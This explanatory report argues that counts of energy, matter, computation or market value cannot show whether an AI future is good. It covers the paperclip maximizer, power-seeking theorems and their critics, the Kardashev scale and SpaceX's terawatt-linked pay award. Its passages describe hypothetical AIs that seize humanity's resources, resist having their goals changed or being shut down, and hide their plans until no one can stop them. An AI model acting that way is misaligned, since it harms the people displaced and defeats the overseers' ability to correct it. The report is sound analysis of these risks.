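# Why counts of resources, matter, energy or computation fail as indicators of a good AI outcome

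## What a resource count measures, and what it would take to indicate a good outcome

A resource count measures how much energy, matter, computation, money or output someone controls or uses, regardless of purpose. A country's electricity supply, the number of processors in a data centre and gross domestic product are resource counts. The number of children vaccinated in a year is not a resource count, because it measures a particular use of resources. Economists rank countries by output, and some astronomers rank hypothetical civilizations by how much power they control. People may want to judge a future with advanced artificial intelligence (AI) the same way, by how much energy its machines capture, how many calculations they perform or how much wealth they produce.

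Two AIs could both be far more capable than any human organization but have different goals. One might work to give people long and happy lives, while the other works only to produce as many paperclips as possible. Both goals take energy and planning, so each AI keeps building solar collectors and computers. Measured power use would be the same in both worlds, even though people are thriving in the first, and in the second the collectors may occupy the land where people used to live.

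In this report, a good outcome is a future that goes well for the beings whose lives matter in it. Philosophers disagree about which beings those are and what makes a life go well, but most of the argument about resource counts holds whoever is right. A catastrophic maximizer is a powerful AI that pushes some quantity as high as it can, where that quantity leaves out what people value. The AI doesn't have to be malicious, and the quantity can be as ordinary as a company's revenue.

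### Why opposite goals can lead to the same purchases

The story of the two AIs assumes that a very capable machine could have either goal, and that either goal would lead it to seek the same things.

The orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, a Philippine island. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, which is as useful for counting sand as for curing disease. He rejects the common objection that a really intelligent machine would notice how pointless the counting is. Even if there are moral facts, he argues, and even if anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, a machine could plan superbly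 while lacking whatever faculty it takes to grasp them. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, conclude that designers have to give a system good goals, since it will not develop them just by getting smarter.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and final goals are possible, not how likely each one is. Bostrom guesses that a machine whose only goal is to calculate digits of pi is probably easier to build than one whose goal is human welfare.

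Instrumental convergence is the claim that a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as acquiring resources. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that a chess-playing robot will resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources without regard for anyone else's safety, unless its designers take special precautions, because these actions serve its goal of playing chess. He called these tendencies drives, meaning only that they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a lecture on the same argument, lists the basic resources as space, time, matter and free energy, which is energy that can do useful work. Bostrom gave the idea its general form in 2012 and included it in his 2014 book on superintelligence.

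Omohundro and Bostrom were mainly warning about dangerous machines, but the two-AI story also needs the benevolent machine to gather resources. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article from an online encyclopedia with many entries on AI safety, covers that case. It compares four goals: making paperclips, making diamonds, keeping a single button pressed for as long as possible, and building a flourishing civilization of happy beings across many galaxies. The test is whether, for every plan, there is a slightly better plan that uses one more joule of energy. This is plainly true for paperclips and diamonds. For the button, more energy can be used for fortresses and repairs, which slightly reduce the chance that the button ever comes up. For the civilization, it can be used to make lives slightly happier and longer. All four goals pass, so all four machines have a reason to use the last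 joule within reach. This argument is about ideal planners and isn't based on measurements, but it is hard to see why the benevolent planner would be an exception by default.

Some goals are bounded, meaning that an agent can fully meet them with limited resources and gains little or nothing from having more. Boundedness restrains resource acquisition less than it seems to, though. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use extra resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that each meets the specification, becoming slightly more confident each time. If acquiring resources has no downside for the AI and it has no better use for them, it keeps acquiring them. In Arbital's description, an agent that would stop has goals it can satisfy in a limited region of space and time with limited effort, and its own scoring penalizes its impact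 on the world. Engineers would have to build in both features deliberately.

Philosophers have also questioned how far instrumental convergence extends. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow supposed that an agent's desires are picked at random and worked out which choices they would tend to favour. He found a bias towards leaving less to chance and towards preserving one's own desires, but he does not count power-seeking among the convergent goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) is more favourable to the idea that power-seeking is convergent. Tarsney tried to avoid the specific assumptions about an agent's surroundings that earlier formal models of resource acquisition rely on. He treats resources as one source of power, and power as the range of outcomes (strictly, of probability distributions over outcomes) that an agent can bring about. When one position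 offers everything that another offers and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to pick it.

Many pairs of positions are harder to rank, though. An agent who finds most outcomes fine wants protection against the few terrible ones, while an agent who finds most outcomes bad wants to raise the chance of the few it likes. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power predicts the choices of both. He concludes that instrumental convergence is most predictive for agents with a realistic chance of near-absolute power, and may predict little in a world with many other agents, where seizing power is risky and takes a lot of resources.

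So the two-AI story is most plausible in the extreme case where a single AI faces no opposition. In a world where other agents can get in the way, a good AI and a bad one might well accumulate different amounts. The count would then be informative, but neither Gallow nor Tarsney gives a reason to expect the good AI to have more.

### Indicator, target and potential

People use resource counts for different purposes, and much of the confusion comes from mixing these up. A count can serve as an indicator, which is evidence that things have gone well, or as a target, which is a quantity someone tries to increase. It can also measure potential, meaning how much someone could do, for good or ill, with the resources they hold.

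A resource count is most useful as a measure of potential. Bostrom points out that the value of resources depends on how they can be used, which depends on technology. A technologically mature civilization could turn matter and energy into living things, run simulated lives on its computers, or build defences around what it already has. Arbital similarly notes that untouched matter sits there until its protons decay or the expanding universe tears it apart, whereas people made out of that matter could have fun. But a resource count doesn't show whether anyone is having fun, because a stock of energy large enough for a trillion good lives could be used to make paperclips instead.

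Omohundro gives an example of a count used as a target, a chess robot with an internal register that records how many games it has won. If the robot's goal is to make that register as big as possible, it can add to the register without playing chess. Omohundro thinks a goal that refers to what people actually want to happen in the world avoids this problem. A goal of capturing as many joules as possible does refer to the world, and building a solar collector is harder than changing a number in a register. But the goal still leaves out everything people want the energy for. A sufficiently powerful machine with that goal is a catastrophic maximizer by definition, and it would almost certainly capture a record amount of energy.

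### The likelihood ratio

Whether a count works as an indicator is a question about probabilities. The likelihood ratio is the probability of an observation if the outcome is good, divided by its probability if the outcome is bad. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, multiplies the prior odds by this ratio:

$$\frac{P(\text{good}\mid\text{high count})}{P(\text{bad}\mid\text{high count})}=\frac{P(\text{good})}{P(\text{bad})}\times\frac{P(\text{high count}\mid\text{good})}{P(\text{high count}\mid\text{bad})}$$

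A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Suppose that good and bad outcomes are equally likely beforehand, and that a high count has probability 0.8 if the outcome is good and 0.9 if it is bad. The ratio is then 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89, and seeing a high count lowers the probability of a good outcome from 0.50 to about 0.47.

These figures are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The bad case gets the slightly higher number because, in some good futures, the AI plausibly respects other people's property and so collects less. Arbital argues that obeying property rights is not a convergent strategy, since a paperclip maximizer strong enough to seize everything would get far more paperclips by ignoring them. A reader who prefers the opposite assumption can swap the two numbers, but the answer then becomes 0.53, which is hardly more useful.

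On the same figures, a low count is stronger evidence than a high one. It has probability 0.2 if the outcome is good and 0.1 if it is bad, so the ratio is 2 and the probability of a good outcome rises to 0.67. This result follows from the assumption that bad AIs seldom limit the resources they use, and it doesn't show that having fewer resources is better. In a fuller calculation, most low counts would probably come from worlds with no powerful AI.

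A high resource count is some evidence that a powerful AI is present. Arbital describes a traveller who lands on a distant planet and finds a structure of giant metal pipes crossed by superconducting cables. The traveller can infer that intelligent beings built it, because mineral formations do not grow superconductors and moving energy efficiently is useful for many different purposes. But because it is useful for so many purposes, the traveller can learn almost nothing from the cables about what the builders wanted.

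The same result holds if the example includes a third possibility, that no powerful AI exists. Suppose this has probability 0.5, and a good AI and a bad AI each have probability 0.25. Suppose also that the probability of a high count is 0.01 without a powerful AI and, as before, 0.8 with a good one and 0.9 with a bad one. A high count then raises the probability that a powerful AI exists from 0.50 to about 0.99, but the probability that the AI is good, given that there is one, is still 0.47.

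To raise the probability of a good outcome from 0.50 to 0.90, an observer needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9, such as a sign that appears in 90% of good outcomes and 10% of bad ones. Ten independent signs with a ratio of 1.1 each would together have a ratio of about 2.6, which would raise the probability from 0.50 to only 0.72. But energy, matter and computing power are not independent. One building programme increases all three, so measuring a second and a third adds little information to the first.

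A capable AI with bad goals might also keep the ratio near 1 on purpose. *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014) describes an AI that finds a way to satisfy its final goal that its sponsor would hate, and conceals the idea until it is too strong for anyone to resist. Until then, outsiders see roughly what they would see from a good AI. This is a problem for many indicators besides resource counts.

### Resources times value per unit

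How much is at stake is a separate matter from what an observer should believe, and a simple formula helps to keep the two apart:

$$V = R \times q$$

The total value of an outcome, V, is the quantity of resources in use, R, multiplied by q, the average good or harm produced by each unit of energy, matter or computation. R affects the size of V, but only q determines whether V is positive or negative. A hundred units at q = +1 give a value of 100. At q = 0 they give a value of 0, which is how many people would score a world of paperclip factories with nobody left in it. At q = −1 they give −100, as might happen if the computers run minds that suffer.

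More resources therefore improve a world only if q is already positive. If the good case has a probability of 0.47, as in the example above, and q is +1 in the good case and −1 in the bad one, the expected value is about −0.06 × R. With 100 units, the possible results are +100 and −100, and the expected value is −6. With a million units, the possible results are plus and minus a million, and the expected value is roughly −60,000. The larger count widens the gap between the best and worst cases without changing the probability of either.

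The formula is a large simplification. It needs a single unit for R, although joules, tonnes and dollars cannot be added together, and it averages q over a whole world in which some may thrive while others suffer. It also omits harms that do not scale with the resources gathered, such as a paperclip maximizer killing everyone alive at the time. The formula is incompatible with some theories of value, on which value does not grow in proportion to resources even when every unit is put to good use.

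## Converted matter: the paperclip maximizer and a model of resource seizure

The simplest resource count is the weight of matter that a machine has turned into something else. In the best-known thought experiment in AI safety, a machine pushes this count as high as it can. Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, imagined a superintelligence (an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field) whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It has this goal because a well-meaning team made a big mistake when designing its goals. The machine turns the whole Earth into paperclip factories, then starts converting space. It resists anyone who tries to change its goal, since a machine with another goal would make fewer paperclips.

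In Bostrom's 2014 version, the AI starts out managing production in a factory, with the final goal of making as many paperclips as it can, and it again converts the Earth first. He treats the story as a case of infrastructure profusion, which the EA Forum entry *Malignant AI failure mode* defines as the transformation of large parts of the accessible universe into infrastructure for a goal that keeps humanity from realizing its long-term potential. The goal doesn't have to involve making things. In *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016) recall AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's speculation that a machine trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, might consume the Earth to build supercomputers.

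Converting the Earth's roughly 6 × 10²¹ tonnes of matter into paperclips would be by far the largest industrial project in history. On most views of what matters, the paperclips would be worth nothing, even before counting the deaths of everyone on Earth. In the formula V = R × q, R is enormous and q is zero. Bostrom designed the case to have this result by choosing a goal that more matter always serves and that people have no reason to share. The story shows that a world can have a very high resource count and still be worthless, but it is not evidence of how often that would happen.

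A friendly superintelligence could convert a similar amount of matter. Bostrom lists the technologies a superintelligence would probably develop, including very powerful computers and self-replicating space probes, before he discusses what its goals should be. He expects that a philanthropic superintelligence could end disease and poverty and give people indefinite lifespans. If it also provided for people on other planets, it would process a great deal of matter.

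### When an agent takes resources from a region

Space contains far more matter than the Earth does, so a machine that doesn't care about people might leave them alone, as the physicist Frank Tipler has suggested. The paperclip story leaves out this possibility. Benson-Tilsen and Soares built a mathematical model to work out when an agent would leave people alone.

Their universe consists of separate regions, each in some state. At every time step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the region's next state depends only on its present state and that action. The agent also has a pool of resources, including machines and techniques as well as energy and matter, which it divides among the regions. Regions affect one another only through this shared pool. The resources assigned to a region determine what the agent can do there, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones.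 The agent can always do nothing. Benson-Tilsen and Soares can represent space travel by making all actions in a distant region useless until the agent has acquired what it needs for the trip.

The agent's goal takes the form of a utility function, a rule that gives every possible state of the universe a score. The score is a sum of separate scores for the regions:

$$U(s)=U_1(s_1)+U_2(s_2)+\dots+U_n(s_n)$$

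Here $s_i$ is the state of region $i$ when the agent stops acting, because only the final state counts. The agent picks a feasible plan that ends with the highest total. It is indifferent to a region if that region's score is the same whatever happens there. It acts in such a region only to get resources for use elsewhere. Extra resources can never hurt this agent, because it can leave them unused.

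A cheap lunch is a plan for one region that always gives back the resources it ties up and at least once produces something new. Benson-Tilsen and Soares have in mind things like solar panels, which take energy to make but later return it. A cheap lunch is compatible with the agent's plans for other regions if it ties up only resources that those plans leave free. Benson-Tilsen and Soares then prove three theorems about when the agent will gather resources in a given region, which could be the one where people live.

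Theorem 1 is about an agent that is indifferent to the region. If a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of the agent's best plans, then at least one best plan includes gathering resources in the region. The proof starts with a best plan that gathers nothing there and swaps in the cheap lunch. The pool of resources is never smaller than it would have been, so the agent can still do everything it planned elsewhere, and it doesn't care what happens in the region. The new plan scores exactly as well as the old one, so the agent has no reason to prefer taking the resources or leaving them.

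Theorem 2 shows that if the cheap lunch provides enough resources for a plan that scores higher in the other regions than the agent could without additional resources, then every best plan gathers resources in the region to which the agent is indifferent.

Theorem 3 extends this to an agent that cares about the region to a limited extent. Suppose the difference between the region's best and worst possible states is worth $\Delta u$ to the agent. If the region's resources raise the agent's score elsewhere by more than $\Delta u$, every best plan again gathers resources from the region.

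These theorems are only about plans with at least one resource-producing action in the region, and installing a single solar panel on an empty hillside would satisfy that condition. They don't show that the agent strips the region bare or that anyone living there comes to harm. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect the proofs to look trivial to anyone who already found Omohundro's argument obvious.

The model is more useful for showing what Tipler would have to prove. Even if there is more energy elsewhere, the agent can take both that energy and the Earth's. Someone who expects the agent to leave people alone therefore has to argue that stripping the Earth would use more resources than it yields. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find this implausible, since each square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day and carries, on average, 10⁸ joules of chemical energy in its plants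 and other biomass.

They respond similarly to writers who expect powerful AIs to prefer trade. In the model, an agent trades as long as trade brings in more than force would. This incentive to trade may well protect people while machines are not much more powerful than humanity as a whole, but it does not protect them from an unstoppable agent that can rearrange the Earth as it likes.

### The Bit Universe

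Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy world called the Bit Universe. Every region contains the same number of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X. The 0s and 1s stand for ordered matter and the Xs for disordered matter. When the agent burns a 0 or a 1, the bit permanently becomes X and the agent gains one unit of energy. Flipping a 0 to a 1 or a 1 to a 0 uses one unit of energy. The agent gives each region a weight of zero or more, and its score is the sum over all regions of the number of 1s times the region's weight.

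This example follows the paper's rules but does not appear in it. Three regions, h, a and b, have four bits each. All twelve bits start at 0, and the agent has no stored energy but as much time as it needs. People live in region h and want its bits to be 1s.

Suppose first that the agent is indifferent to h and gives a and b a weight of 1 each. If it left h alone, it could burn four of the eight bits in a and b and set the other four to 1, for a score of 4. If it burns the four bits in h, it has to burn only two elsewhere and can set the remaining six to 1, for a score of 6. By Theorem 2, the agent must therefore take something from h. In fact it takes all four bits, leaving h as XXXX.

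Now suppose the agent gives h a weight of 2 and the other regions a weight of 1 each. It burns six bits in a and b and uses the energy to set the two bits left over elsewhere to 1 and to change h to 1111, which is what the people in h want.

| | Agent indifferent to h | Agent that weights h most |
|---|---|---|
| Bits burned in h | 4 | 0 |
| Bits burned in a and b | 2 | 6 |
| Bits set to 1 in h | 0 | 4 |
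| Bits set to 1 in a and b | 6 | 2 |
| Energy harvested | 6 | 6 |
| Final state of h | XXXX | 1111 |

An energy meter would read six units in both worlds. Both worlds also have the same amount of processed matter, because each agent has burned or flipped all twelve bits, and the same number of finished products, because both end with six 1s. If these two agents were the only possibilities, the likelihood ratio for each of these measurements would be exactly 1, and an observer could tell the worlds apart only by looking at where the 1s are.

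The totals match because making each 1 requires burning another bit, so twelve 0s can yield at most six 1s. An agent that wants more 1s than it has energy to make will reach that limit whichever region it favours.

An agent that cares about h may still burn it. If the agent gives h a weight of 1 and the other regions a weight of 3 each, it burns all of h, as the indifferent agent does, and the meter again reads six. Theorem 3 applies because h is worth at most 4 points to the agent, while the energy from burning it raises the agent's score in the other regions from 12 to 18.

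A high weight on h is not enough either, unless the agent and the residents want the same thing. If the people in h wanted the pattern 0101, the agent that weights h most would still set all four bits to 1. Benson-Tilsen and Soares warn that, whatever the agent's values, it does not leave h alone but sets the bits there to 1 or burns them. They expect real people to fare badly under such an agent, because human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's, and because a maximizer pushes the world into an extreme state.

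In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad points out that this expectation goes well beyond the proofs. He also finds the indifferent case unsurprising, comparing it to his own lack of concern for the welfare of coffee beans, which he grinds every morning. If an agent does care, its designers choose the weights, and he would expect them to give h a large one, so the agent would move resources into the human region, not out of it.

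Thorstad is right that a large weight on h reverses the flow of energy. But this helps people only if the agent scores their region as they would, and the pattern 0101 shows how it might not. His objection also doesn't make the energy meter a better indicator of the outcome. Careful designers would make the bad case rarer, which raises the prior odds of a good outcome, but the meter reads six whether energy flows into h or out of it.

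### Do most goals lead to seizing power?

The agents in the Bit Universe harvest so much because they always want more 1s. It is harder to say how many other goals would have the same effect, and several researchers have tried to settle this with theorems about power. The best known are by Alexander Turner and colleagues, in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Thorstad examined them in his 2024 paper and again in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026).

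Turner and colleagues treat the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. Each state carries a reward, and the agent follows a plan that earns the highest total, giving less weight to rewards that come later. The power of a state is, roughly, how well an agent can expect to do from there on if its rewards are uncertain:

$$\text{Power}(s)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\big[V^*_R(s)-R(s)\big]$$

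In this formula, $V^*_R(s)$ is the total that the best plan earns from state $s$ when the rewards are $R$. Turner and colleagues subtract $R(s)$, the reward for the present state, because power concerns only the future. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. The symbol $\mathbb{E}_R$ means the average over the possible rewards.

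They prove that, for most reward functions, a state has at least as much power as another if it offers a copy of all the other state's possible futures. They also prove that an action leading to more such options tends to be the best one, provided that the agent has no other way to reach those states. To determine what holds for "most" reward functions, they shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way and count how many shuffles favour each side.

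For example, suppose a patient agent can either shut down for good or stay on and settle permanently in one of two rooms. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two rooms. In four of them the reward of 3 is in a room, so the agent stays on, and in the other two it shuts down. With 99 rooms and 100 different rewards, the agent stays on in 99% of the assignments.

This theorem is about options, and having more options isn't the same as having more joules. Turner and colleagues connect the two only in a conjecture. They extrapolate from their results that agents which give later rewards nearly full weight tend to accumulate resources, to the detriment of any other agents around. That conjecture would matter most for a resource count, but the theorems don't establish it.

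Thorstad's main objection is that agents could find power useful without pursuing it to catastrophic lengths. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity depends on what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue certain goals so far that, if they succeeded, they would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. That is much harder to show than that power would be useful to many agents. Thorstad says money would be useful to him, but he wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law.

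He also objects to predicting an agent's behaviour by counting states. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep and from which it can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If that prediction is right, engineers have an easy way to make dangerous AIs harmless. If it is wrong, because a clever agent would see that the sheep-counting states are much alike, then the number of states an action makes reachable is a poor guide to what the agent will do, including whether it avoids shutdown.

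The 2026 paper also objects to drawing conclusions from shuffled values. Someone who values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100 would, after a shuffle, value robbing her at 1 and helping her at −100. It doesn't follow that this person came close to being a robber. People don't get their values at random from their upbringing, and Thorstad thinks a capable AI doesn't get its values at random from training either, even if the training is highly imperfect. In 2022, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculated that different reward settings would train different internal goals into a capable agent, and that most settings would therefore produce agents that seek power. This is a possible reply to the objection and a reasonable guess, but Turner and colleagues' theorems contain no model of training that could support it.

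Thorstad's evidence about training is also thin. He asked OpenAI's language model GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and to say whether it would infect all living people with tumours to speed up the research. It refused and gave the right moral reasons. Its answer to this hypothetical question shows that it can recognize a monstrous plan, which counts against the idea that a machine would blindly follow a badly worded instruction. The answer is much weaker evidence about what an AI would do in a long task with real tools and something to gain.

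Gallow reaches doubts similar to Thorstad's through a different argument. The biases he found make some choices more likely without guaranteeing them. One is a bias towards keeping options open, which does not necessarily favour taking control of everything. As Thorstad reports, Gallow argues that disempowering humanity could close options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. An agent with this bias also need not try to make its options as secure as possible.

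Gallow also objects that if power is defined as useful, the claim that agents want it becomes uninteresting. Tarsney quotes this criticism and tries to answer it. He considers a new position that widens what an agent can bring about in every direction, so that it can improve its odds of getting whatever it wants. He proves that an agent with random goals chooses this position with probability 1. The agent will also accept at least a small risk of a bad outcome to reach it, and this willingness to take risks for power is more than a matter of definition.

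He suggests that money, energy and computing power could extend an agent's options in this way, since they help with almost any goal. This is the closest of these results to a theorem about resource counts, although Tarsney admits that it requires quite a bit of idealization. It applies equally to benevolent and malevolent agents, so to the extent that it holds, it pushes the likelihood ratio towards 1.

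Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney explains why they can't all be ranked by how much power they give an agent. For example, with four possible outcomes, an agent in one position might be able to rule out any single outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. In a second position, it might be able to raise any single outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that is happy with every outcome except one is certain to be satisfied in the first position, but has only a 5/6 chance in the second. An agent that wants just one outcome has a 1/3 chance of getting it in the first position and a 1/2 chance in the second, so neither position gives both agents more power.

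Power also differs from matter in that several agents can have it at once. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so willing to defer to the others that any one of them could have chosen the toppings. By his definition, they all have absolute power over the pizza. A tonne of iron can't be both a bridge and a pile of paperclips, so an agent that gathers matter is more likely than one that gains power to leave other people with less.

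Tarsney makes no general claim about how much more likely power-seeking is, but he thinks a 50/50 chance that the first superintelligent agent will seek power would be more than enough reason to worry. That is a fair point about risk, though Thorstad would presumably ask for evidence that the chance is anywhere near that high. They disagree mainly about whether the goals of real AIs will be close to random. Thorstad expects even imperfect training to rule out the worst goals, while Tarsney leaves the question open and says the goals might be benign.

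### When good and bad AIs gather different amounts

If Thorstad is right, fewer AIs will try to take everything, so a bad outcome is less likely to begin with. But resource counts become informative only if good and bad AIs differ in how often they stop early. If both are equally likely to stop early, a high count is equally likely in both cases, and the likelihood ratio is still 1.

Some bad AIs may have bounded goals. Suppose an agent in the twelve-bit example wants exactly two 1s in region a and nothing else. The Bit Universe's scoring rule doesn't allow this goal, but the general model does. The agent needs only two units of energy, and it may get them by burning two of the four bits in h. Theorem 1 permits this, although Theorem 2 no longer requires it. The people in h then lose half their region while the meter reads two. A real AI might keep gathering resources to make sure it had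 succeeded, like Bostrom's AI with a fixed number of paperclips to make. The agent in the model has no reason to, because it can foresee the result of every plan exactly.

Good AIs may also take fewer resources than they could, which would lower resource counts in good worlds. Bostrom wrote in 2003 that if a superintelligence's benefits were enormous, even a tiny share would guarantee a person a very long and very good life. An AI that served only the people alive today could therefore stop long before it ran out of matter. Some of Thorstad's proposed safeguards would have a similar effect. For example, he suggests that designers could have an AI ignore any act that people would be too likely to judge morally catastrophic, which would rule out many ways of getting resources.

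A high count raises the probability of a good outcome only if bad AIs stay at a low count more often than good AIs do. Suppose that the probability of a good outcome starts at 0.50, that 30% of bad AIs have bounded goals and stay at a low count, that 10% of good AIs hold back, and that all the others reach a high count. The likelihood ratio of a high count is then 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and the probability of a good outcome rises to 0.56. If instead half of the good AIs hold back and only 10% of the bad ones have bounded goals, the ratio is 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and the probability falls from 0.50 to 0.36. The power-seeking theorems can't be used to choose between these cases, because Turner and colleagues and Tarsney consider all possible goals together and don't separate the good ones from the bad.

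## Captured energy: the Kardashev scale, SpaceX and effective accelerationism

Power is easier to add up than matter because the power used by factories, computers and living bodies can all be measured in watts (joules per second). Astronomers can therefore rank civilizations, real or imagined, by how many watts they use. The best-known ranking is the Kardashev scale, which the rocket company SpaceX was using in 2026 to describe where humanity should be heading. A movement called effective accelerationism goes further and treats growth in energy use as the direction of life itself.

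### A scale for detecting signals

The Soviet radio astronomer Nikolai Kardashev published the scale in 1964, in a paper called "Transmission of Information by Extraterrestrial Civilizations". Astronomers had recently found a puzzling new type of radio source, as Prisco recounts in *Elon Musk's plans refer to an idea conceived in the 1960s*, and Kardashev wanted to know whether people on Earth could detect a transmission from another civilization. That depends partly on how much power the senders can put into the signal, so he sorted civilizations by their energy supply. A Type I civilization had an energy supply close to Earth's at the time, a Type II civilization could use the whole output of a star, and a Type III civilization could use the output of a galaxy.

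Power is the right quantity for an astronomer deciding where to point a telescope, because a kind civilization and a cruel one with the same transmitter produce equally strong signals.

In the 1970s the American astronomer Carl Sagan turned the three types into a continuous scale:

$$K=\frac{\log_{10}P-6}{10}$$

P is the power a civilization uses, in watts, and log₁₀ P is the exponent that turns 10 into P. In this version, Type I means 10¹⁶ watts, far more than humanity used in 1964 or uses now. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) puts humanity's power use in 2024 at about 2 × 10¹³ watts, which has a logarithm of 13.30 and gives a K of 0.73. A civilization that used the Sun's full output, about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, would have a logarithm of 26.58 and a K of 2.06.

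The logarithm makes humanity look closer to Type I than it is. At a K of 0.73, humanity uses only one five-hundredth of the power that Type I requires, because each step of 0.1 means ten times as much power. In 2023, researchers estimated that humanity would move from 0.7276 to 0.7449 by 2060, which would take about 50% more energy. Their lead author, Antong Zhang, told Prisco that reaching Type I would probably take millennia on current trends.

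Zaza Osmanov, a physicist affiliated with the SETI Institute, told Prisco that the scale is almost the only scientific framework for objectively assessing a civilization's technological level, by which he meant its ability to harness energy. It is reasonable to use a resource count this way, to measure what a civilization could do. Scientific American's *What is the Kardashev scale, and can we climb it?* objects to using the scale as a goal, because the scale leaves out people's understanding of themselves, their society and their art. The formula's only input is P, so a civilization that has eliminated disease has the same K as one with no people left, if their P is the same.

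### SpaceX's first step to Type II

On 30 January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) for permission to operate up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. The FCC's public notice quoted the company's description of the system as the "first step towards becoming a Kardashev II-level civilization" (FCC, 2026). In the filing, SpaceX also gave the more immediate reason that AI is driving explosive growth in demand for data (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

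The FCC approved the plan on 25 November 2026, with conditions. According to IBTimes UK's *Donald Trump's FCC Clears Elon Musk's Million-Satellite Plan Despite Concerns Over Collisions* (2026), SpaceX must have one satellite in service by November 2033, 100,000 by 2035, half a million by 2038 and all one million by 2040, or lose the authorization. About 17,000 satellites are in orbit now. TechRadar's *FCC clears SpaceX's 1-million-satellite Starmind constellation* reports that the decision covers only specific radio links, such as backup connections and emergency commands. SpaceX must also file a final plan for avoiding debris before placing any of the satellites above 600 kilometres.

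Los Angeles Times' *SpaceX gets approval for 1 million data center satellites* (2026) reported that Amazon's Kuiper Systems, the satellite company Viasat and the American Astronomical Society had asked the FCC to refuse approval. The concerns in the FCC's filing included collisions and improper disposal of satellites. A collision does the same damage whether the satellite's computers were designing medicines or writing spam, so these objections, like the deadlines, don't concern what the computers are used for.

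SpaceX's *S-1/A*, the amended prospectus for its stock-market listing in June 2026, also refers to the scale. The company defines Kardashev Type II as a civilization that harnesses the full energy output of its star, and describes an expanding spacefaring civilization that would eventually reach Type II. Under a share award described in the prospectus, part of the pay of Elon Musk, SpaceX's founder and chief executive, depends on a resource count.

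On 23 March 2026 SpaceX granted Musk 302,072,285 restricted shares in 12 equal portions. Each portion has its own target for the company's market value, rising in steps of $500 billion from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. Musk receives none of the shares outright until SpaceX has also completed data centres away from Earth that are "capable of delivering 100 terawatts of compute per year". He can vote the shares in the meantime, but he must still work for the company when its board certifies that it has met the conditions.

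A terawatt is a trillion watts, and 100 terawatts is five times the power humanity uses today. The prospectus describes data centres by the electricity they draw, as engineers often do. "Per year" is harder to interpret, because a watt is already a rate. It may mean data centres that run on 100 terawatts, or enough new ones each year to use another 100 terawatts. The second reading is possible because SpaceX elsewhere describes a factory that would produce "one terawatt of compute hardware each year". The table gives the results for both.

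| Power in use | Watts | K |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity in 2024 | 2 × 10¹³ | 0.73 |
| Humanity plus 100 terawatts | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 0.81 |
| Humanity plus 100 terawatts a year for ten years | 1.02 × 10¹⁵ | 0.90 |
| Type I | 10¹⁶ | 1.00 |
| The Sun's full output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 2.06 |

On the first reading, multiplying humanity's power use by six raises K by only 0.08. On the second, SpaceX would take humanity to Type I in about a century, but reaching Type II at the same steady pace would take almost four trillion years. The million satellites would be a small part of this. To use 100 terawatts between them, each would need 100 megawatts, which would require about a quarter of a square kilometre of 30%-efficient solar panels.

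K would rise from 0.73 to 0.81, and the engineering condition in Musk's award would be met, whether the computers looked for cures, ran a surveillance state or worked out how to make more paperclips. The condition on market value is a little harder to meet, because someone has to want the shares, although the buyers might be AIs.

In its prospectus, SpaceX gives aims beyond capturing energy. It says its goal is for AI to become "a force for human flourishing", and it argues that solar power in orbit would take pressure off electricity grids on Earth. If that works, capturing more energy will have helped people. But an observer would have to look at the grids and the people to find out, because the number of terawatts in orbit would be the same either way.

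In another award, made in January 2026, SpaceX granted Musk a billion restricted shares that depend on market value and on a permanent human colony on Mars with at least a million inhabitants. A machine that had killed everyone could not meet the colony condition, so it rules out one kind of catastrophe that the terawatt condition allows. But it does not require the inhabitants to be healthy, free or glad to be there.

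### Capturing a star

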